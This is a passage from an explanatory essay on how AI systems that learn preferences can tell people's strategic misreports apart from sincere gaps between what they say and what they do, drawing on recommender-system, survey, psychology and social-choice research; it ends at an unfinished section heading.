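# Telling strategic misreporting apart from sincere gaps between what people say they value and what they do

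## What is being compared when a learner checks words against deeds?

Many AI systems have to estimate what people want in order to be useful to them. A social media feed ranks posts by how much a user is likely to care about them, and developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. A *learner* is an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the inference. Its two main kinds of evidence are reports and behavior. A *report* is what a person tells the learner about their values or preferences, whether by rating a film, ticking interests on a list or typing a request. Behavior is what the person does, such as opening, buying or skipping something, or watching it to the end.

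What people say and what they do often disagree. For example, someone may ask for serious news and click on gossip. A learner that acts on either has to interpret the disagreement. Some people exaggerate to push the system in the direction they want, while others mean what they say but fall short of it. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and courts have all had to ask whether comparing words with deeds can tell these people apart.

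### Why learners use both

Netflix collected star ratings for years. As MacRumors (2017) reported, some members gave documentaries five stars and silly movies three, yet watched the silly movies more often, and the company decided that viewing was the more important signal. Part of the mismatch may have come from a misunderstanding. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, which announced the end of the stars, explained that many members were confused about what the stars did. People were used to rating as reviewers, because star ratings on shopping and review sites go into a public average. A member who gave a documentary five stars may have meant that it was good, not that they wanted to watch another that night. When Netflix tested thumbs up and down instead, which members understood as a way to teach the system their tastes, it received 200% more ratings.

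For a while, recommender systems (programs that choose what to show each user) relied more on behavior than on ratings. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) noted in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the industry had widely abandoned systems that drew on ratings, because they were worse at predicting what users did. That test is slightly circular, since behavior will nearly always look like the best evidence when the aim is to predict behavior. Meanwhile, Facebook was adding surveys. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, described surveys that had asked users since 2019 whether a post was worth their time. Gupta argued that likes and comments capture an immediate reaction, while answers that people give mostly outside that moment offer a more complete picture of what they find valuable.

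Language models have since made people's words far easier to use. Meta's October announcement, *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), describes tools that let Facebook users say in their own words what they want more or less of in their feed. The ranking system combines that text with thousands of behavioral signals and adjusts within the same session.

### Why neither settles what a person values

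A *revealed preference* is inferred from a person's choices, while a *stated preference* is taken from what the person says. Following an approach that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, economists have mostly trusted revealed preferences, on the grounds that choices have real consequences and statements have few. AI researchers adopted this habit. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), those who try to learn human preferences from behavior often assume that people choose rationally. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds the same influence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. According to that paper, developers who use this method have substituted preferences for values.

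Retirement saving shows why it is hard to infer people's values from their behavior. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, discuss four American companies that changed what happened to new employees who did nothing. When employees had to sign up for the savings plan, between 25% and 43% were in it six months after joining the company. When they were enrolled automatically but could opt out, between 86% and 96% were. The change probably didn't affect how much workers cared about old age. Their enrollment reflected the default, procrastination and perhaps what they took to be their employer's advice, as well as what they wanted.

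Similarly, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement-based ranking picked for them. Another limit would remain even with better measurement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that behavior is informative only about choices people actually face, and that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system ought to do. Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Franklin and colleagues, showed that observation cannot determine both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it without added normative assumptions.

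What people say about their values can also be inaccurate. They may shade their answers, the phrasing of a question can change what they say, and they can be sincerely mistaken. *How people know their risk preference* proposes that people judge their willingness to take risks by looking back on their experiences and inferring what they prefer. If that is right, someone answering a question about their own values is inferring them from evidence, much as the learner does. They have better access to the evidence but can still be wrong.

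Beshears and colleagues would not take self-reports at face value, but they think it would be strange to work out what someone really wants without considering that person's own view. They add that people sometimes use both self-reports and behavior to send signals to others.

People's actions can misrepresent what they value, just as their words can. Suppose a survey asks how much people would donate to a new public park. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, argue that respondents have reason to overstate the amount, because enthusiasm makes it more likely that someone will offer the park, and they can decide about paying later. When donations are collected, the same people have reason to give less than the park is worth to them and let others pay. The survey figure is then too high and the donations are too low, so the donations are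 not an accurate standard for judging the survey answers.

### How a cross-check measures a gap

A *say-do gap* is a difference between a person's report and the preference their behavior suggests. A *cross-check* is any procedure that tests a report against behavior. It needs a measure of each and a rule for how large a difference counts as a gap.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) made a simple comparison of stated and revealed preferences among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. The researchers used the number of posts they engaged with as the measure of revealed preferences. To state their preferences, participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar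 content they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when a participant engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but gave that type of content one coin or none. In the group the researchers went on to analyze, participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them any more than with low-quality ones.

The study cannot be used to estimate how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had one, turning away the four respondents who did not, and the final sample was only 20. Participants also answered somewhat different questions in the two tasks. The feed task had a running timer and an instruction to act on instinct, while the coin task was about an ideal. Even people who are perfectly candid in both can be expected to give somewhat different answers.

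How closely words and deeds appear to match also depends on the measure. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app and compared the interests that 698 users had selected with the articles they opened. For 77% of them, the category they opened most was among their stated interests, but shuffling the stated interests among users at random still produced a match 62% of the time. Agreement looked much weaker on Park's other measure, which compares the categories a user named with the three they opened most. It divides the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. Someone who names politics, sport and science but mostly opens sport, business and celebrity news has one category in common out of five, a score of 0.2. The average in the audit was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

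So the same users look fairly consistent on one measure and rather inconsistent on the other. Their clicks were also an imperfect record of taste. About 65% came through the app's headline sections, and a click shows only that someone opened an article, not whether they read it. Park therefore doesn't treat a gap as anyone's failure, and lists breaking news, habit and interface design among the possible explanations.

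### Leverage and the reasons behind a gap

*Leverage* is how much a change in a person's report changes what the learner does. Without leverage, a person has no motive to distort the report. In survey economics, Carson and Groves similarly call a question consequential when respondents believe their answers have at least some chance of influencing a decision they care about. If there is no such chance, respondents gain nothing by choosing one answer over another.

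Real systems differ a good deal in how they combine what users say they want with what they do. When Instagram introduced its own list of adjustable topics in December 2025, a vice president of the company said in Fast Company's *Instagram's new feature finally gives you (a little) more control* that a user's choices would be "one input" and that other content would still appear. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a post beginning "Dear algo" shifted the writer's feed for up to three days in an early test. Social Media Today's *Threads Tests New Way to Manually Guide Feed Algorithms* added that the change might last longer if the writer then engaged with the content.

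A *strategic misreport* is a report that differs from what the person believes about their own values and is meant to influence what the learner does. A *sincere gap* is a say-do gap in which the person believes their own report. Some cases fit neither definition. "Dear algo" posts are public, so somebody might ask for more poetry purely to impress their followers. That request is insincere, but it is meant to influence the followers, and any effect on the feed is incidental.

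### False, insincere and unmatched reports

A person's report of what they value is false if it misdescribes their values, insincere if they do not believe it, and unmatched if their behavior suggests they value something else. People who notice an unmatched report readily call it false or call the person a liar, but these are separate charges.

Philosophers have long distinguished falsity from insincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. A lie can therefore be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade turns out to be there.

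Reports about one's own values come apart in the same way, and behavior adds a further possibility:

- **False only.** A worker who cares most about safety says he wants his pension in his employer's stock, believes it and invests accordingly, because he wrongly thinks the stock is safer than a diversified fund.
- **Insincere only.** A man who is convinced he dislikes musicals tells a streaming service that he loves them, to please his wife. He watches one every week, and has in fact come to love them without admitting it to himself.
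- **Unmatched only.** A smoker who wants to quit says so, and lights another cigarette.

The smoker's case is common. Beshears and colleagues cite American figures showing that 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. The pension case is common too, since workers in one survey they cite rated their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund.

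A cross-check of the three men passes the worker, whose report is wrong, and the husband, who does not believe his own. It flags the smoker, the only one whose report is both accurate and honest. A cross-check detects mismatches, so inferring insincerity requires further evidence or assumptions.

The word "lie" is also awkward here because its traditional definition requires a listener whom the speaker takes to be a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists robots among the things one cannot lie to, though it allows that one can lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's ATM. Whether an exaggerated request to a feed is strictly a lie may therefore depend on who the user thinks is behind the feed. "Strategic misreport" avoids this problem because it applies based only on what the person believed and what they were trying to bring about.

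### Mara's feed

Mara tells a reading assistant that 80% of her feed should be long articles, but when she chooses freely, long articles make up 50% of what she reads. She shares the feed with two housemates, and the assistant takes all three people's requests into account.

On one reading, Mara wants 80% and gives in to short clips. She believes what she told the assistant, and it is true. Her evenings simply do not go the way she would like. On the other reading she wants 50%, and her reading habits suit her fine. She says 80% because she expects her housemates' requests to drag the shared feed below the mix she wants, and she is pulling the other way. The first is a sincere gap and the second a strategic misreport. The assistant has the same two numbers in front of it either way. (It could also be some of each: Mara might want 65%, exaggerate a little and slip a little.)

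What the assistant should do depends on which reading is right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who assumes the guest wants more because the bowl is empty can make matters worse despite good intentions. But a host who never refilled anything would be no better, since a guest who has finished the salad may well want more.

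If Mara wants 80% and gives in to clips, she is like the guest who wants the bowl moved. The assistant should give her stated figure real weight when it builds the feed, and perhaps make the clips a little harder to reach. Lowering her figure to 50% because of what she clicked would give her more of what she had asked for help avoiding. If she wants 50% and is overstating, what she reads is the better guide, and the assistant should treat her as wanting 50%. Taking her at her word would then do her no harm, but it would move the shared feed away from what her housemates had asked for and teach her that exaggeration works.

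## What, besides lying, makes people say one thing and do another?

People often sincerely intend to do something and then don't do it, which psychologists call the intention-behavior gap. They usually measure it by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six earlier reviews covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behavior. Squaring that correlation shows that intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behavior.

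Correlations can't show whether intentions cause behavior, since people may simply intend what they already do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), therefore pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behavior by 0.36. Two later, narrower meta-analyses that Conner and Norman review also found that behavior changed less than intentions. Intentions rose by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41 in 25 experiments on exercise or diet, and by 0.45 and 0.15 in 11 on exercise alone. The figure of 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, because behavior also rose by 0.20 in 15 further experiments that failed to change intentions significantly, so something else was probably affecting behavior too.

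Among 1,670 students in *From Intention to Enactment*, 35% of those who intended to exercise regularly were not doing so. The figure was 82% among the older adults in *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults*. An intention is narrower than a value, since a person can value exercise without planning to do any. But these respondents had little to gain by misleading a researcher, apart from looking good, and many still did not do what they said they intended to do.

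### Weak will and broken resolutions

*Weak will*, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Some philosophers have denied that it happens. R. M. Hare thought that the purpose of judging that one ought to do something is to guide action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*, 2008). In his view, someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to stop now" will stop if they can. If they carry on, either they were unable to stop or they did not really think they ought to. Hare concluded that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is to study what they do. A learner that always relies on clicks over requests applies much the same rule.

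The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from J. L. Austin against Hare. The ice cream at a dinner is cut into one portion per guest, and Austin takes two, without losing control or snatching. Austin observed that people often give in to temptation calmly and "even with finesse". Inability does not explain such cases, and it is hard to believe that everyone who behaves this way secretly approves of it.

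Donald Davidson, writing in 1970, was certain that people act against their better judgment, but he could see why it looks impossible. Two plausible principles seem to rule it out:

- If someone wants to do A more than B and believes they are free to do either, they will do A if they intentionally do either one.
- If someone judges that A would be better than B, they want to do A more than B.

Together these imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge to be worse. Davidson's solution was to separate the judgment that A is better in light of everything one has considered from the unqualified judgment that A is better. A detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, a weak-willed person sees that the reasons on balance favor stopping, but never reaches the unqualified judgment that stopping is better,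 and carries on. They have not contradicted themselves, but Davidson still considers them irrational because they do not do what they think the reasons support.

Many later philosophers think Davidson's account leaves out the ordinary case. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who has already drunk much of a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." He has concluded without qualification that he should abstain, so Davidson has to say that Sam has misdescribed himself, which is hard to accept.

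A learner can leave that dispute open. If Sam tells a shopping assistant that it would be best for him to drink less, he is giving his own assessment of his options. His continued drinking shows what tempts him and when, but it does not refute that assessment. Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* explains how a long record of choices can miss what someone wants overall. A smoker may prefer giving up to never giving up, but still prefer to smoke each cigarette on offer, since a single one does little harm. The record then contains only choices to smoke, even though the smoker would rather give up than never do so.

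A person's considered judgment can also be worse than the impulse that overrides it. In Nomy Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought it best to finish her chemistry PhD, and she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her own judgment, but she has good reasons to quit. A learner that always favored what people say on reflection over what they do would sometimes hold them to a bad plan.

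Holton thinks philosophers are wrong to define weakness of will as acting against one's own judgment. On his account, it is a failure to keep a resolution, which is an intention formed partly to withstand expected temptations. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but eats it anyway. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, but most people would not call him weak-willed. Breaking a resolution isn't always weakness, though. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, does well to give up when the thirst becomes severe. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and a co-author later tested how people use the term, and tentatively concluded that people apply it to a loose cluster of cases that neither account quite captures.

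The distinction matters to a learner even if ordinary speech blurs it. Both versions of the meat-eater would say they ought to give up meat, and both buy steak, but the one who keeps vowing to stop would probably welcome fewer steak recipes, while the other has not asked for any help. It also matters when people say what they want, because temptation can change their judgment as well as their conduct. Someone may sincerely ask for long articles in the morning and just as sincerely say at midnight that clips are fine.

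### Habit

A habit is an action that repetition has made automatic, so a familiar cue sets it off whatever the person's current goal. Someone sits down on the sofa and opens a video app before thinking about what to watch or judging whether to watch at all. Habits also change more slowly than goals, so a record of behavior may reflect what a person used to want.

In Conner and Norman's figures, the correlation between intention and behavior drops from 0.42 to 0.22 when the analysis controls for past behavior. Habit could explain part of that drop, though past behavior also reflects lasting tastes and circumstances. Habits can also narrow the gap between intention and behavior. In *From Intention to Enactment*, the students who intended to exercise and did so had the most automatic exercise habits. Another 8% of the students exercised regularly without meeting the study's threshold for intending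 to, so some people do more than they say they intend to.

When the cause is habit, what people say is a better guide to what they want now than what they do, though their behavior better predicts what they will do if nothing around them changes. Their behavior may not even show what they enjoy. Edmund Henden, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people with addictions may keep taking a drug after it stops giving them pleasure.

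### Wanting to become different

*Aspiration* is trying to acquire a value one does not yet fully have. The philosopher Agnes Callard's example is learning to appreciate classical music. A beginner's reason for doing this is hard to state, because they cannot yet appreciate the music's value. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that aspirants act on a distinct kind of reason. They know that their appreciation is defective and feel the need to improve it, so they act partly for a value they expect to understand only later. In the meantime, they may need incentives that a music lover would not, such as a grade or a treat for sitting through the concert.

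Someone trying to acquire a taste for string quartets may ask a music service for them and then skip them after two minutes. Both are accurate evidence, the skips of her present taste and the request of the taste she wants to develop. If the service dropped the quartets because she skipped them, it would cut her attempt short. It might well do the same by playing her nothing else, as if she already loved them.

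She can truthfully say "I want to get into classical music", but not yet "I love classical music". Suppose the service offers only a box marked "I love this", and she ticks it, knowing it is false, to get more quartets. By definition, she has made a strategic misreport. But she is working against only her own tastes, and the service gave her no accurate box to tick.

*Endorsed self-improvement* is a change in one's own conduct that a person wants and would accept help with. Writers usually describe it using Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. Franklin and colleagues call these higher-order wants meta-preferences, and give the example of people with sexist or racist instincts that they wish they did not have. Suppose a manager tells a hiring assistant that she wants help judging applicants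 fairly, but she lingers over the men's applications. If the assistant inferred her values from where she lingered, it would reproduce the instinct she wants to lose.

Such reports show which way a person wants to change, but the learner may still have to ask how much the person wants it and which methods they would accept. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to be different should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, and that some people feel their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than reflective ones. People also care how a change comes about. Someone who wants to read more serious news has not agreed to covert manipulation, which could leave them with tastes whose origin they do not understand.

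### Too little money or time

Some gaps between what people say they value and what they do come from limited options, without any lapse or inner conflict. A father of three may like the theatre far more than television but watch television every night because tickets and babysitters are expensive. His viewing reveals his preference only among the options he can afford, and a record of clicks or purchases rarely shows what those options were.

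Conner and Norman report that health intentions predict behavior less well among people in more deprived circumstances. They suggest that the same goal may be harder to reach for someone with fewer opportunities and less time. In *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) pooled 92 exercise studies with 47,548 participants and also found that the link between intention and behavior varied with socioeconomic status.

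The father's report shows what he would choose if he had more money or free evenings, while his viewing shows what fits his life now. The report is useful if the learner can look for cheap matinees. A cross-check that ignores this difference will tend to flag poorer people more often than equally honest richer people.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

People can also recognize what they like but describe it badly. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* using choices between lotteries. American adults recruited online first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still visible, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers excluded people who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative, which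 left 267 subjects.

For each subject, the researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the 13 earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, and had both predict the new choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. A copy given no information about the subject was right 65% of the time, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

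Strategic misreporting is an unlikely explanation. The agents' choices could determine a subject's bonus, so anyone who misdescribed their preferences was mostly risking their own money. Ellis and Huang traced the difference to how the subjects wrote their instructions. They had Claude read each subject's 13 choices and write instructions on that person's behalf. An agent that followed Claude's instructions was right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the agent that saw the choices. The subjects' instructions averaged about 240 characters and Claude's about 1,550. The subjects used words like "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about expected value. Written instructions can evidently convey the preferences shown in a person's choices, but most subjects did not manage to write such instructions. This can be hard for AI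 models too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

The people with the most complicated preferences lost the most accuracy by having to describe them. Suppose someone takes a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of risk preferences should not flip, but many people's do. This effect is related to the Allais paradox. Subjects who showed no reversals did about equally well with choices and instructions. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by about four points for the agent with the instructions and by under three for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more reversals had more to explain, such as how they weigh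 probabilities as well as how much they value money.

The agent based on a subject's choices was more accurate for 46% of subjects, the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor judges of which agent was more accurate for them. When asked which should act for them, 56% of the subjects for whom the agents differed in accuracy picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance.

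When the gap is of this kind, the learner should give more weight to what people do than to what they say, whereas with weak will it should do the opposite. But the experiment could treat later choices as the truth only because choosing between lotteries involves little temptation. Ellis and Huang note that impatience or a wish to look good would make it unclear which preference an agent should match.

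### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Sometimes what people say does not match what they do because they had no firm view to report. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would not recognize them. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. If a person answers the same question differently that often, some of their answers will also conflict with their behavior, even if they are honest.

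Not all of the changes were noise, since some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a learner should give more weight to their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case it should give more weight to the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that learners also need to collect people's reasons.

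Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many of the human ratings used to train chatbots are not preferences. They draw on Philip Converse's finding in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people have no real opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude, and answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

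They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which struck the rater first. These proportions cover only inconsistent cases and depend on judgment, so they do not show what share of all ratings reflects no real opinion. But inconsistency can have large effects. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

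A learner can still infer something about what a person takes into account from a constructed preference, provided it does not treat one answer as a standing instruction. It can infer almost nothing from a non-attitude, which is neither a strategic misreport nor a sincere gap. For example, someone who scores a greeting at 50 because the form requires a number is not trying to steer the chatbot and does not believe the greeting is worth 50 to them.

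### Believing a flattering report

Suppose Mara is happiest with a feed that is half long articles but sincerely thinks of herself as someone who wants 80%. The belief is pleasant, makes her look thoughtful to her housemates, and wins her a larger share of the feed they all use. She treats each evening of clips as an exception and never adds them up, but she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

By the definitions, this is a sincere gap, because Mara believes her 80%. It would be a strategic misreport only if she knew the figure was inflated and gave it to influence the feed. Hare described another way of speaking that is hard to classify. People who say "I really ought to read more serious things" sometimes mean only that respectable people would say they should. That may be true, but they have not reported a value of their own.

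The self-deceived Mara arguably doesn't belong in the same category as a smoker who cannot quit, because her belief may depend on what she gains from it. If the flattering answer had put her at a disadvantage, she might have looked harder at how she spends her evenings. Her housemates lose as much as they would if she had lied. Self-deception may even serve her better than lying, because she can answer follow-up questions without having to remember what she made up. She also may not fully believe her figure, since someone who avoids looking at her reading history may have a fair idea of what is in it.

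These objections are reasonable, but they matter more for deciding how far to trust her figure than for deciding whether to treat her as a liar. Mara couldn't act on a warning against lying, because she thinks she is telling the truth. Showing her the reading history might change her mind, whereas a liar would already know what it shows. But her sincerity should count for little when the assistant divides up the feed, because if she would be happiest with 50%, then 80% is equally wrong whether or not she means it.

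Self-deception can also remove the gap between what people say and what they do. Alison McIntyre, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, considers people who break a resolution and then persuade themselves that keeping it was not best. They would pass a check that compares their words with their deeds, while someone who broke the same resolution and admitted the lapse would fail. McIntyre argues that the person who admits the lapse is typically more rational.

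## Why would anyone misreport their values to an AI system?

People have a reason to misreport their values to an AI system when a false report would bring its behavior closer to what they want than an honest one would. The clearest cases arise when one system serves several people, because it cannot give all of them what they ask for.

### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose Mara and her two housemates share an assistant that sets the percentage of long articles in their feed to the average of what the three of them report wanting. Mara wants 50%, and each housemate honestly reports 35%. If Mara is honest too, the feed contains (50 + 35 + 35) / 3 = 40% long articles, ten points fewer than she wants. Raising her report by three points raises the feed by one, so she can get the 50% she wants by reporting 80%, since (80 + 35 + 35) / 3 = 50%.

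The 80% depends on her housemates' reports as well as her own taste. If they had each reported 45%, she would have needed to report only 60%. If she had nine housemates at 35% instead of two, the feed would reach only 41.5% even if she reported 100%.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, define a person's "regret" as the most they could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. Measured in distance from the feed she wants, Mara's regret is ten points. Each housemate's is five, because either of them could bring the feed down to 35% by reporting 20%. So all three have a motive to exaggerate, and Mara's advantage lasts only until the others act on theirs:

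| | Mara's report | Each housemate's report | Long articles in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Only Mara exaggerates | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| The housemates respond | 80% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Mara goes as high as she can | 100% | 2.5% | 35% |

In the last row, nobody can do better by changing only their own report. The housemates get exactly what they want, and Mara gets less than she would if everyone reported honestly.

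Averaging generally gives people a reason to exaggerate. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe an earlier result for groups that divide money between two projects by averaging everyone's proposals. If all the members want different divisions, only one outcome is stable. In that outcome, everyone who wants more for a project than it gets proposes giving it the whole budget, and everyone who wants less proposes giving it nothing. At most one person proposes something in between, and that person gets the division they want.

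Puppe and Rollmann tested averaging in a laboratory, where groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Participants mostly gave extreme answers when the best strategy was easy to spot, and did so less often when it was not. Someone who wants more than the average for one project and less for another can find it hard to tell which way to exaggerate. Most feeds are far more opaque, so people who would exaggerate when answers are simply averaged may not know how to do so with a feed.

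### Training a model that many people share

Chatbot developers also combine many people's reports, though less visibly. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit one scoring model to all the comparisons, usually without giving it the annotators' identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They proved that, with hidden context, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to an alternative.

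Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. That is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the grant. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much they care. They also proved that no amount of comparison data is guaranteed to show which answer does the most good on average.

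A student who badly needs the grant information therefore has reason to seek extra influence, and under Borda count a student can gain some by misreporting. Suppose five students compare essay advice, grant information and campus trivia. Three prefer essay advice to grant information, two prefer the reverse, and all five put trivia last. If everyone is honest, essay advice wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and grant information wins 7, so the assistant favors essay advice. If the two who want grant information pretend to prefer trivia to essay advice, essay advice drops to 6 wins while grant information still has 7, so the assistant favors grant information.

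Those two students told the truth about grant information and gave false answers only about trivia, so checking whether they really read about grants would find nothing wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that annotators can have this incentive, but did not study whether annotators act on it. One person among thousands has very little influence, and a hired annotator may never use the finished chatbot. The incentive matters more when the annotators are also the users, as in the admissions example, or when a group coordinates.

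### Misleading a system that serves only one person

A person may misreport their values even to an AI system that serves only them and would do what they want once it understood them. People often deal with systems that misunderstand them, and a false report can be the quickest way to correct the misunderstanding.

TiVo, an early digital video recorder, recorded shows it predicted its owner would like. In Time's *A TiVo into Your Soul*, a columnist asks for a political talk show, a war film and a British sitcom, and wakes to find that the machine has also recorded four other shows, two of them in Spanish, which the columnist does not speak. After seeing what it was set to record next, the columnist spends a Sunday afternoon correcting it with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Such corrections can be honest. But suppose someone watches one recipe and half their feed turns into cooking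 videos, when they wanted a few. If they can only correct this with a thumbs-down, they may give one to a recipe they enjoyed.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports similar tactics in a survey of 100 American TikTok users. One said that when their feed gets too dark, they press "like" on animal videos and comedy they don't enjoy, to "get off the darker content for a bit". Another watches videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they are not interested. About 60% of respondents said they did something to influence their future feed.

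That 60% is not a rate of misreporting, because many respondents made sure to watch what they wanted more of (21%) or used likes and follows (17%), which can be entirely truthful. The respondents were also older than typical TikTok users and were describing their own habits. Still, in a later survey of 100 users of various platforms, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*) similarly found that 68 had interacted with something to change their own recommendations and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason.

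People also hide tastes because someone else might see them. Haupt and colleagues asked how people would use TikTok if it had a private mode that recorded nothing. Ten participants said they would watch things they avoid now, such as embarrassing videos, and nine said they would watch things they like but do not want filling their feed. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, one person avoided interacting with mental health posts so that others would not learn of their interest.

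A person may have to say something false to keep a taste hidden, though keeping quiet about it is not misreporting. For example, a man who shares a television with his parents might hide his taste for romances by telling the streaming service that he dislikes them, so that none appear on the home screen. This is a strategic misreport because he says it to change what the service displays.

### Getting what is reserved for other people

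Sometimes an AI system offers a benefit only to people with a particular value. Suppose a shopping assistant gives a discount on plant-based food to customers who say they are trying to eat less meat. A customer with no such plan can get the discount by claiming to have one. This works even if the assistant can accurately predict the customer's tastes from past purchases, because the discount depends on what the customer says.

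Recommender systems can create similar incentives without anyone planning it. A platform that sorts new users into groups in effect reserves each group's content for people who look like members. Haupt and colleagues modeled this with two groups of users, a majority and a minority, and three types of content. In one version of their example, both groups enjoy 90% of mainstream videos. The majority also enjoys all the videos made for it, and the minority enjoys 90% of those made for it. Neither group likes the other's videos. The platform shows everyone an equal mix, records what they choose, and then shows each person only one type of content.

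The majority can watch whatever it likes, but minority users skip mainstream videos, even though they would enjoy nine in ten of them. If a minority user watches mainstream videos and happens to see few of the minority's own, the system may class that user with the majority and recommend the wrong content from then on. According to Haupt and colleagues, minority users will also watch videos of their group's type that they do not enjoy, so their behavior becomes more stereotypical than their real tastes.

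In this model, the platform has the same goals as its users. Users still mislead it because it has to guess their tastes from a short record, and a wrong guess harms them. They mislead it by choosing what to watch, so their behavior is no more honest than an exaggerated request.

### Boosting something for other people

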